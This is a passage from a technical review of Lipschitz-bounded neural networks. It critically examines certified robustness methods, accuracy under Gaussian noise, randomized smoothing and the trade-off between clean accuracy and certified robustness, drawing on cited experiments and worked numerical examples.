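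Getting a valid bound therefore requires computing the exact spectral norms after training. This takes very little work compared with training, but Abdeen and colleagues don't report doing it, and they present the product of the √τ values as the certificate. On MNIST, RS-LMI's value of 10.3 is close to Lip-Loop's 9.8. This isn't evidence that the sketch preserves the bound, although they treat it as confirmation, because the 10.3 is an unverified estimate and the 9.8 is a bound for a different network.

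### Results on larger networks

The second experiment compares RS-LMI with GloRo, which trains with the product bound, and two versions of LipDiff. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presented LipDiff as a method for estimating Lipschitz constants. The second version, LipDiff-Ex, computes eigenvalues exactly.

| Data and network | Method | Clean accuracy | Reported L | Time in seconds | Memory |
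|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | GloRo | 99% | 25.97 | 450 | 194 MB |
| | LipDiff | 98% | 14.76 | 179 | 2,640 MB |
| | LipDiff-Ex | 97.3% | 13.08 | 559 | 1,534 MB |
| | RS-LMI | 98.8% | 15.09 | 39 | 214 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | GloRo | 77% | 35.45 | 5,520 | 0.51 GB |
| | LipDiff | 80% | 14.82 | 2,777 | 60.05 GB |
| | LipDiff-Ex | 78% | 18.52 | 36,000 | 51.39 GB |
| | RS-LMI | 83.13% | 13.58 | 1,102 | 0.24 GB |
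| ImageNet, ResNet18 | GloRo | 35.5% | 195,633 | 2,157 | 5.28 GB |
| | LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 | 116.8 GB |
| | LipDiff-Ex | infeasible | – | – | – |
| | RS-LMI | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 | 5.41 GB |

RS-LMI has the smallest bound only on CIFAR-10, although according to the caption it achieves the tightest bound. Both versions of LipDiff have smaller bounds on MNIST, and LipDiff has a smaller one on ImageNet. It's also impossible to tell from the table which bound is tightest, because the table doesn't include lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants.

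The claim about time and memory is better supported in the comparison with LipDiff. RS-LMI was the fastest method in all three cases and used far less memory than LipDiff, although GloRo used slightly less than RS-LMI on MNIST and ImageNet. But the basis of the comparison is unclear. LipDiff is an estimation method and has no accuracy of its own, so Abdeen and colleagues must have combined it with some form of training, which they don't describe. The ImageNet time of 26 minutes is also surprisingly short. Training a ResNet18 from scratch on more than a million images that quickly would normally take many processors, so the figure may refer to a single pass through the data or to a network that had already been trained.

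Taken at face value, the bounds imply very different certified radii. With Lip-Loop's bound of L = 9.8 on MNIST, an image with a logit margin of 5 has a certified radius of 5 / (1.414 × 9.8) = 0.36. A perturbation of that length could change each of the 784 pixel values by about 0.013.

For RS-LMI on ImageNet, even a logit margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.0001, or 10 / (1.414 × 65,464). Changing a single colour value by one of the usual 256 brightness levels is the smallest possible change to a stored image, but it is a perturbation of length 0.004. This is 36 times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. To certify a radius of 0.14, a common benchmark, the network would need a logit margin of about 13,000.

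### Building the constraint into the weights

Wang and Manchester use a formula, which they call a direct parameterization, to convert any values of a set of free parameters into the weights of a network whose LipSDP bound is at most a chosen L. Ordinary gradient descent on these parameters can't break the constraint, so training needs neither a solver nor a penalty to enforce it.

Wang and Manchester's method uses the fact that a matrix of the form PPᵀ never has negative eigenvalues. If the matrix in the LipSDP condition, with its signs flipped, has this form, the condition holds automatically. The difficulty is choosing P so that the blocks for the multipliers are diagonal. The method does this with the Cayley transform, which converts unconstrained matrices into a pair A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Wang and Manchester prove that the method can produce every network that satisfies the LipSDP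 condition for the chosen L.

The same construction gives a new kind of layer, the sandwich layer:

output = √2 · AᵀΨ · σ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹B · input + b).

Here σ is the activation function, b is the bias, and Ψ is a learned diagonal matrix with positive entries. The layer is 1-Lipschitz for all parameter values. To see why, take a layer with one unit. The condition on A and B becomes A² + B² = 1, so we can write A = cos θ and B = sin θ. Ψ cancels, and the layer's slope is at most 2 · |cos θ · sin θ| = |sin 2θ|, which is never more than 1.

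Ψ and the links between neighbouring layers allow individual weight matrices to have spectral norms well above 1, which is how the network with a bound of 1 could have a product bound of 65.9. In a curve-fitting test with L = 10, the steepest slope Wang and Manchester found in a sandwich network was 9.4, giving a tightness ratio of 1.06. With orthogonal layers, which keep every spectral norm at 1, the slope was about 6.5 and the ratio 1.55.

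The tighter condition also helped on images. Wang and Manchester trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-100, which has images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The networks had 48 million parameters and L = 2. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Layers | Clean | Attack of size 0.14 | Attack of size 0.28 | Attack of size 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 52.2% | 42.5% | 34.3% | 27.4% |
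| Sandwich | 57.5% | 48.5% | 40.2% | 32.9% |

The sandwich network was more than five points better in every column. Even a sandwich network with 3 million parameters had higher clean accuracy (54.2%) than the large orthogonal network. In a separate test, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters had 46.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 35.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14.

Sandwich layers require extra computation for the Cayley transform. For convolutions, Wang and Manchester apply this transform after a Fourier transform, which treats the image as if it wrapped around at the edges. *LipKernel* (Pauli and Wang, 2024) parameterizes the convolution kernels directly, so the trained layers are ordinary convolutions that need no extra computation. The method also covers pooling and zero padding.

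Direct parameterization solves the speed problem and gives a bound that holds by construction, apart from rounding errors. Wang and Manchester compared it with other Lipschitz-bounded layers and with a plain network, but not with networks trained with different strengths of weight decay. The orthogonal networks are a stronger baseline for certification, and the five-point improvement over them is better evidence for the semidefinite condition than any of the MNIST comparisons with weight decay.

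## Does a smaller Lipschitz bound mean better accuracy under Gaussian noise?

A smaller Lipschitz bound often goes with better accuracy under Gaussian noise, but it predicts that accuracy only roughly. The bound L limits how widely noise can scatter the logits around their average. It doesn't usefully limit how far the average moves, and it doesn't account for the margins. In one set of experiments, networks with almost equal bounds differed in accuracy by 16 percentage points under the same noise.

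### Noise is long but rarely points the wrong way

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of n pixel values has a length of about σ√n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at σ = 0.1 the length is about 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. It varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. For a CIFAR-10 image, the length at the same σ is about 5.5.

Certified radii are much shorter. Tsuzuku et al. and Høier and Zach both reached median radii of about 1 on MNIST, and most other methods gave smaller ones. A radius of 0.3 covers MNIST noise only up to about σ = 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white.

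A perturbation outside the certified radius may still be harmless. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the image lies at distance d from it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The classifier therefore errs with probability

Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. With d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this is Φ(−5), or about 1 in 3.5 million, even though the noise is more than five times as long as the distance to the boundary.

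A curved boundary can reverse this result. For example, a two-class classifier's logit gap could be 1 minus the distance from the original image. The gap is then positive inside a ball of radius 1 and negative outside it, so the certified radius is 1. At σ = 0.1 on MNIST, the noise has length 2.8 and almost always lands outside the ball, so the noise accuracy at this image is about 0%. A flat boundary at distance 1 gives the same certified radius but a noise accuracy of almost 100%. The two classifiers also have the same margin and Lipschitz constant, so these three quantities together don't determine the noise accuracy.

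### What L does guarantee

Let g be the correct class's logit minus the logit of one rival class. As in the derivation of the certified radius, a perturbation of length r changes g by at most √2·L·r, so g has a Lipschitz bound of K = √2·L.

If g is linear, its value under noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most Kσ, however many pixels the image has. The values of other Lipschitz functions can't spread much more than that. Let M be the median of g under noise. At least half of the noisy images have a gap of M or more, and every input within t/K of one of these has a gap of at least M − t. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the probability of lying within t/K of a region that has probability one half is smallest when the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. That probability is then Φ(t/(Kσ)), so g falls more than t below its median with probability at most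 Φ(−t/(Kσ)).

The better-known version of the theorem uses the mean. The probability that g falls at least t below its mean is at most

exp(−t²/(2K²σ²)) = exp(−t²/(4L²σ²)).

This table shows both versions, with t = 3 and σ = 0.1, for the semidefinite and plain MNIST networks that Pauli and colleagues trained in 2020.

| Network | L | Limit on falling 3 below the mean | Limit on falling 3 below the median |
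|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 8.74 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Plain | 96.6 | 98% | 41% |

For the semidefinite network, a gap that averages 3 under noise will rarely turn negative. With ten classes, though, the chances of losing to each of the nine rivals can add up to as much as 47%. For the plain network, the limit is too weak to be useful, but the network may do well anyway. Dividing all the logits by a constant still doesn't change the limit, because t and L shrink by the same factor.

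These formulas are not certificates, because noise can also move the mean away from its value on the clean image. A Lipschitz bound limits this shift only to about Kσ√n. For the semidefinite network that is 12.4 × 2.8 = 35, far more than a typical margin. The classifier with the ball-shaped region has K = 1, and its mean gap falls by the full 2.8, from 1 to −1.8. Finding the mean for a real network requires running it on many noisy copies of the image, which also lets one count the errors directly.

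The bound that L gives on the scatter can also be far too loose. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of g under noise is at most σ² times the average squared slope of g over the noisy images. Accuracy under noise therefore depends on typical slopes near the data. L must cover the steepest slope anywhere, so if a network is very steep in a small region that the noise almost never reaches, L is large but the scatter is small.

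### The optimizer experiments of 2023

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared ordinary networks that differed only in their optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam and RMSProp rescale the step for each weight separately, so weights with small gradients also change quickly. They trained a small convolutional network on the two simplest data sets and an 18-layer ResNet on the other five. None of the networks used weight decay or batch normalization.

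The table gives the product bound and the accuracy at the strongest noise, in the order SGD, Adam, RMSProp. Each number is an average over three training runs.

| Data set | σ | L | Clean accuracy (%) | Noise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 3.8 / 5.8 / 6.2 | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | 95.6 / 89.3 / 90.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 3.8 / 8.1 / 5.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 84.3 / 78.9 / 78.7 |
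| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 26.8 / 28.7 / 37.8 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | 68.7 / 58.5 / 61.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 40.4 / 41.9 / 41.7 | 59.8 / 61.1 / 60.4 | 41.3 / 24.9 / 29.5 |
| SVHN | 0.07 | 22.7 / 30.5 / 28.3 | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 93.8 / 91.5 / 91.9 |
| Caltech101 | 0.32 | 18.5 / 26.2 / 45.8 | 70.8 / 72.3 / 73.8 | 43.5 / 8.6 / 33.2 |
| Imagenette | 0.32 | 24.0 / 28.6 / 27.1 | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 50.2 / 17.7 / 17.2 |

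SGD gave the smallest Lipschitz bound and the highest accuracy under noise on all seven data sets. Ma and colleagues conclude that smaller Lipschitz constants explain why networks trained with SGD are more robust.

The comparison between Adam and RMSProp doesn't support this explanation. The network with the smaller bound had the higher noise accuracy on only two of the seven data sets. On Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, RMSProp had a much larger bound than Adam but was almost four times as accurate under noise. The sizes of the differences in bound and noise accuracy don't match either. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% larger than SGD's, but its noise accuracy was 16 points lower.

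One possible reason is that the product bound is looser for some networks than for others. The margins may also differ, but Ma and colleagues don't report them. Another of their experiments suggests that the networks may also differ in which directions they are sensitive to.

They split Gaussian noise into ten frequency bands, from coarse patterns that vary slowly across the image to fine checkerboards, and gave the noise in each band the same length. Noise in the coarsest band lowered the accuracy of all three kinds of network by similar amounts. Finer noise had little effect on the networks trained with SGD but often a large effect on the others. Natural images contain much less fine detail than coarse structure, so the training data have little influence on how a network responds to fine patterns.

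Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs and predicts the class from the sign of its output. In the training data, the first input is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and the second is always 0. The outputs x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ are then equal on clean data, so they give the same accuracy, but their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 3.16. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 on both inputs, their error rates are 2% and 26%. For linear classifiers with the same outputs on clean data, a smaller Lipschitz constant therefore means better accuracy under noise.

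Ma and colleagues analysed this kind of model mathematically. Gradient descent never changes the weight in a direction that the data don't use. A simplified version of Adam, which moves every weight by the same amount per step, can increase that weight. In a test with three inputs, the squared length of the final weight vector was about 15% larger with the simplified Adam than with gradient descent. In deep networks, L does not determine the noise accuracy in this way, because the slope varies across the input space.

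Batch normalization mattered more than the choice of optimizer on CIFAR-10. With SGD, adding it raised clean accuracy from 90.2% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy at σ = 0.08 from 68.7% to 43.3%. Under noise, it also narrowed SGD's lead over the other optimizers from 7–10 points to about 4.

### High noise accuracy without worst-case robustness

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues separates noise accuracy from worst-case robustness. They took a vision transformer that others had pretrained on ImageNet and used SGD to fine-tune only its final part on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table compares the transformer with the ResNet they trained from scratch.

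| Network | Clean | Noise, σ = 0.32 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 89.4% | 50.2% | 70.7% |
| Pretrained transformer | 99.2% | 91.3% | 6.2% |

The transformer was far more accurate under noise, but a small attack changed nearly all its correct predictions. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, so no method could certify its predictions at a radius of 0.5 for more than 6.2% of the test images. Pretraining on a much larger set of images probably explains most of the transformer's advantage under noise. A network can evidently become much more accurate under noise without becoming more robust to worst-case perturbations.

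### Lipschitz-bounded networks on noisy and corrupted images

Few researchers seem to have tested networks with a certified Lipschitz bound on standard noise or corruption benchmarks. Pauli et al. and Abdeen et al. plotted accuracy against noise level for their MNIST networks, but their networks with weight decay were already about six points less accurate on clean images.

*RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (2023), which describes a software package for networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, compares one such network with an ordinary one on images with uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε. The ordinary network quickly loses accuracy as ε grows, while the Lipschitz-bounded network keeps its accuracy until ε reaches almost 80% of the maximum pixel value. Uniform noise of that size has a standard deviation of 0.45. The difference is large, but it comes from a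 plot of two networks in a software demonstration, and the ordinary network had no protection against noise.

*Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) tested small ResNets trained with a Lipschitz penalty on CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise from σ = 0 to 0.5. It reports that they outperformed the baseline under distortion, but the training also used noise, so the penalty may not be the main cause.

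The most systematic test is in *CTBENCH*. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained networks with six methods based on interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take. These methods give a different kind of certificate, against perturbations that change every pixel value by up to ε, and they don't control a Euclidean Lipschitz bound. The researchers then tested the networks on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, versions of the usual test sets with corruptions such as noise, blur and brightness changes. The training data included none of these corruptions.

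On MNIST-C, which has 15 types of corruption, certified training improved on ordinary training for most corruptions but failed on changes in brightness. The effect depended strongly on the corruption. For example, certified training helped with images reduced to their edges, but adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, did better on images with added stripes. Methods with higher certified accuracy didn't reliably do better on corrupted images, and the size of ε in training usually mattered little. Mao and colleagues report consistent results for CIFAR-10-C.

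However, their score is the accuracy on corrupted images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. This makes little difference on MNIST, where every network had a clean accuracy of at least 98%. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 91.3%, while the network trained with plain interval bounds for ε = 8/255 had 48.5%. Even if corruption didn't affect the certified network, the ordinary network would classify as many corrupted images correctly with a score of only 53%. The best method at ε = 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, which the ordinary network would match on corrupted images with a score of 86%. A higher score on CIFAR-10-C therefore doesn't establish that a certified network classifies more corrupted images correctly.

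### Training on noisy images

An engineer who cares about noise accuracy can simply add noise to the training images. For a linear model with weights w and a squared-error loss, we can calculate the effect exactly. If z is the noise, the average loss is

average of (w·(x + z) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

The Lipschitz constant of this model is ‖w‖, so training with noise adds a penalty on the squared Lipschitz constant. This penalty is the same as weight decay with strength σ².

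For deep networks and small σ, training with noise roughly penalizes the average squared slope near the training images. That average limits the scatter under noise, but it can be small even when L is large. For example, a layer with 784 inputs that stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and shrinks all others to zero has a Lipschitz constant of 4. But a random perturbation has only about 1/28 of its length in that direction, so the layer typically multiplies its length by 4/28, or 0.14.

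*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a penalty with this limitation. The method pairs each training image with nearby points drawn from a Gaussian distribution and penalizes the network when the ratio of output change to input change exceeds a chosen L. On MNIST, with L = 0.032 and the weakest penalty, 87% of the pairs still exceeded L, and the average ratio was 0.049. The paper states that L is not the network's Lipschitz constant and gives no certified radius.

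With a penalty 100 times as strong, fewer pairs exceeded L, but the networks also became less accurate on clean images. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 30.7% on a version of Imagenette and from 78.1% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10, though it barely changed on MNIST. So even a penalty on typical slopes, which is weaker than a bound on all slopes, can greatly reduce clean accuracy on natural images.

### Turning noise accuracy into a certificate

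Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over copies of an image with Gaussian noise, uses accuracy under noise to prove robustness in the worst case. From the vote counts, it computes a lower limit p₁ on the true probability of the winning class and an upper limit p₂ on that of the runner-up. Both limits hold with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized smoothing* (2019) that the certified radius is

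R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The formula relies on the same fact about flat boundaries as the concentration bound. If an image lies at distance d from a flat boundary, noise leaves it on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so Φ⁻¹(p) = d/σ. Moving the image by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, and no other shape of boundary allows a larger change. So Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most r/σ for the winning class and rise by at most r/σ for the runner-up. The two values can't become equal until 2r/σ reaches their original difference, which gives the formula.

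With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. On CIFAR-10, this noise has a length of about 14, over 40 times the radius. For a two-class linear classifier with exact probabilities, the formula gives the true distance to the boundary.

Smoothing in effect creates a function with a known Lipschitz bound, because Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the Lipschitz constant of the network itself. But the certificate applies only to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. It also needs many runs, and Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, cite this sampling as a reason to prefer Lipschitz bounds.

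A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) measures this trade-off on ImageNet. Its method removes most of the noise with a separate denoising network and fine-tunes an existing classifier on the denoised images.

| σ | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
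|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.1% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 66.2% | 60.7% | 54.0% | 46.4% | 39.4% |

The zeros come from the number of samples. If all 10,000 votes go to one class, the highest p₁ we can claim with 99.9% confidence is 0.9993. This limits the radius to 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

Two years earlier, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reported 60.0% at radius 0 and 29.5% at radius 2 for σ = 1. That method also removed the noise before classifying the image. At this noise level, the later method is better by 6 points at radius 0 and 10 points at radius 2.

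Larger certified radii don't always come with better accuracy on corrupted images. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, where corruptions have five levels of severity. SmoothAdv trains the smoothed classifier on attacked images, and MACER adds a term to the loss that rewards larger certified radii.

| Training | Accuracy, mildest corruption | Accuracy, most severe corruption | Mean certified radius, all levels |
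|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 68.6% | 59.6% | 0.343 |
| SmoothAdv | 68.1% | 58.6% | 0.447 |
| MACER | 73.5% | 63.5% | 0.409 |

SmoothAdv had 30% larger radii than plain noise training but was slightly less accurate at both levels. MACER was better than plain noise training in every column.

### Adding a spectral penalty to smoothing

Smoothing works with any network, but a smaller Lipschitz bound may still help. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, studied a variant of smoothing that adds Gaussian noise to the weights as well as to the image. They derived a limit on the error rate of such classifiers that holds within a certified radius. Smaller spectral norms of the weight matrices lower this limit and enlarge the radius.

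Jin and colleagues penalize similarity between the rows of a matrix instead of computing the spectral norms. Two rows of length 1 give a spectral norm of √2 if they are identical, but only 1 if they are perpendicular. To measure the similarity with little computation, they send noisy images through a copy of the network without its activation functions. The correlations between the outputs equal the cosines of the angles between the rows of the product of all the weight matrices. Computing the penalty once per pass through the training data adds only 0.5–3.3% to the training time.

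This penalty controls the product bound only indirectly. In the worked example for LipSDP, with weights diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the product of the matrices has perpendicular rows, so the penalty is at its minimum, but the product bound is 100. Jin and colleagues use weight decay to control the lengths of the rows. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they found that the product of the spectral norms fell as they strengthened the penalty. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy on the training data.

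Jin and colleagues tested certified accuracy on those two data sets as well as on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images. In all four cases, the penalty kept accuracy high and gave what they call a "modest" increase in certified radius. They show the results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The radii also scale with σ, which they set to the largest noise level that lowered accuracy by about 2 points on MNIST and 5 on the other data sets. If the networks with the penalty tolerated more noise, part of the gain may have come from a larger σ.

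The results aren't comparable with those of standard smoothing, because Jin and colleagues also add noise to the weights and use a different formula for the radius. For σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, their formula gives a radius of 0.25, while the standard formula gives 0.32.

### Report both the level and the drop

A network that outputs "frog" for every image has the same accuracy with noise as without it, so its accuracy drop is zero and its ratio of noise accuracy to clean accuracy is 100%. It is as robust as a classifier can be by any measure based only on the change in accuracy.

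The same problem affects less extreme networks. With ten equally common classes, strong enough noise pushes every classifier's accuracy toward 10%. A classifier that starts at 50% can lose about 40 points, while one that starts at 90% can lose about 80. The weaker classifier will tend to have the flatter accuracy curve even if it is no more accurate than the stronger one at any noise level.

Measuring changes in the output instead of accuracy doesn't solve this. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) uses the mean squared difference between a network's outputs with and without noise, but warns that measuring robustness makes no sense if the network doesn't fit the data well. For a classifier, dividing all the logits by 10 also makes this measure 100 times smaller without changing any predictions.

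Noise accuracy alone can also mislead. If a method raises accuracy from 80% to 85% on clean images and from 70% to 75% on noisy ones, the classifier is better but still loses 10 points to noise. On MNIST, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found that SGD was 0.3 points less accurate than Adam on clean images but 6.3 points more accurate at σ = 0.32, so it lost 6.6 fewer points to noise. Readers need the clean accuracy and the noise accuracy at several values of σ to tell these cases apart. Tuning the competing methods to the same clean accuracy also helps, because any difference under noise then comes from how much accuracy each method loses.

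## Must a small Lipschitz bound cost clean accuracy?

A small Lipschitz bound need not reduce accuracy by itself, because dividing the logits by a constant makes L as small as we like without changing a prediction. Combining a small bound with margins large enough to certify a useful radius can lower accuracy. On MNIST, networks can do this with no loss of accuracy, as they did with Kuang and colleagues' penalty on the product bound. On natural images, networks with useful certificates are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable or comes from the training methods.

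### Separated classes allow an accurate, robust classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. They call a data set r-separated if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart. For any such data set, they construct a classifier that labels every image correctly, even after any perturbation smaller than r.

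The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An image of class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the image changes its distance to each class by at most the distance moved, so no score has a slope above 1/r. A move of less than r therefore changes each score by less than 1. The score for y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction is still correct.

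"Every possible image" of a class includes images that nobody has collected, so this proves that the classifier exists but doesn't show how to build it. Yang and colleagues could only check whether the available images are separated. They removed a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, then measured distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value.

| Data set | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
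|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack size, as the argument requires. They guarantee less for Euclidean perturbations. The Euclidean distance between two images is at least their largest pixel difference, so CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. The guaranteed radius is half that distance, 0.106, which is below the usual benchmark of 36/255, or 0.141.

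Prach and Lampert (2024) filled this gap for the training images in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network that certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at a radius of 1. Two images certified at that radius with different labels must be at least 2 apart, so almost all training images with different labels are much further apart than the benchmark requires.

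Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test images, which is normally not allowed, to see whether ordinary architectures can represent a robust classifier. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attack. These architectures evidently have enough capacity, but the experiment doesn't show whether training can find such a classifier without the test images.

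### A 1-Lipschitz function can have any decision boundary

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument that applies even when the classes aren't separated. For any two-class classifier, let f(x) be the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by r changes f by at most r, so f is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. The sign of f gives the same predictions as the original classifier. The certified radius, which for a single score with L = 1 is |f(x)|, equals the true distance to the boundary, so no valid certificate could be larger.

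That shows that a suitable function exists, but a network still has to represent it. Béthune and colleagues rely on a theorem that certain 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The theorem assumes limits on the row sums of the weight matrices, while the networks in their experiments have orthogonal matrices, so it doesn't directly apply to them. The experiments are still good evidence that these networks can represent complicated functions. One network learned the distance function of a Koch snowflake, a shape with an almost fractal outline. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which requires memorizing the images.

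Neither result guarantees useful certificates, because if the original boundary passes within 0.01 of an image, the certified radius at that image is at most 0.01.

### When the radius is too large for the data

Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart, and we want to certify a radius ε. If d is less than 2ε, a classifier can label both images correctly but cannot certify both. Certification forces a loss of clean accuracy only if d is less than ε, because certifying one image then means giving the other the wrong label.

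At ε = 0.141, no two CIFAR-10 training images force a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, since images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart. Theoretical examples of an unavoidable trade-off usually assume that classes are closer together. In one by Tsipras and colleagues, both classes follow Gaussian distributions, which overlap because they extend to infinity. Yang and colleagues point out that the result also requires perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class centres.

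### How the loss sets the operating point

Even when nothing forces a trade-off, the loss function can create one. Suppose we have 20 images on a line, with nine of class A at position 0, ten of class B at position 3, and one more of class A at position 4. A 1-Lipschitz function f gives each image a score, which is positive for B and negative for A. Training divides the scores by a temperature T and then minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For two temperatures, the best possible functions are:

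| T | Scores at 0, 3 and 4 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.3 | Certified at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.38, 0.62, −0.38 | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| 1 | −1.64, 1.36, 0.36 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With T = 1, increasing the margin of a correctly classified image noticeably lowers the loss. The best function therefore misclassifies the single A image at position 4 to give the ten B images next to it larger margins. With T = 0.1, extra margin on correctly classified images barely lowers the loss, so correcting the one error lowers it more.

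At a radius of 1.2, a classifier has to give up either some clean accuracy or some robustness, because the A image lies only 1 away from the B images. Both are achievable at a radius of 0.3, and the loss function alone causes the five-point drop in accuracy with T = 1.

Dividing the scores by 0.1 multiplies them by 10, so training a 1-Lipschitz network with T = 0.1 is the same as training a network with L = 10 and T = 1. The margins grow by the same factor as L, so the larger L doesn't directly weaken the certificates, but it does change which function has the lowest loss.

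Béthune and colleagues attribute much of 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for poor accuracy to the default temperature of 1. After tuning the temperature or the margin in the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network that had no batch normalization or residual connections.

Very high temperatures cause the opposite problem. The loss then favors a large average margin, with misclassified images counted as negative margins. Suppose the classes alternate along a line, with A at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and B at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The function with the largest average margin rises by 3 from each A to the next B, then can fall by at most 1 before the next A. Its scores keep rising along the line, so a single threshold can't separate the classes. With 20 images in each class, its accuracy is at most 52.5%, even though the classes don't overlap.

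A margin offset ξ gives more direct control. The training algorithm subtracts ξ from the correct class's logit before computing the loss, so a margin smaller than ξ counts as an error. Lipschitz-margin training does this with ξ = √2·c·L, where c is the target radius.

Ordinary networks have no fixed L, so training can lower the loss by scaling up the logits. For example, if the inputs are −1 and 1 with opposite labels and the score is wx, increasing w always lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes it. In an MNIST network trained by Béthune and colleagues, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold in 25 epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Growing logits have the same effect as a falling temperature. Images that are already classified correctly soon contribute almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to move the boundary away from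 them.

Prach and Lampert trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 and changed only the loss function. Their loss divides each image's logits by their standard deviation plus t. With t = 0.1, training can reduce the loss by scaling up the logits, but with t = 0, multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect on the loss.

| t | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.141 |
|---|---|---|
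| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

Both networks have L = 1. The first is about as accurate as an ordinary convolutional network, so the bound itself barely reduced accuracy. The 16-point drop came from training for larger margins. No tested value of t did well on both measures.

### LiST: letting calibration choose L

Choosing L or the temperature usually requires training many networks. Chiron and colleagues developed LiST to automate this choice. It searches for the L at which the network is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated network is 80% confident in each of 1,000 predictions, about 800 are correct.

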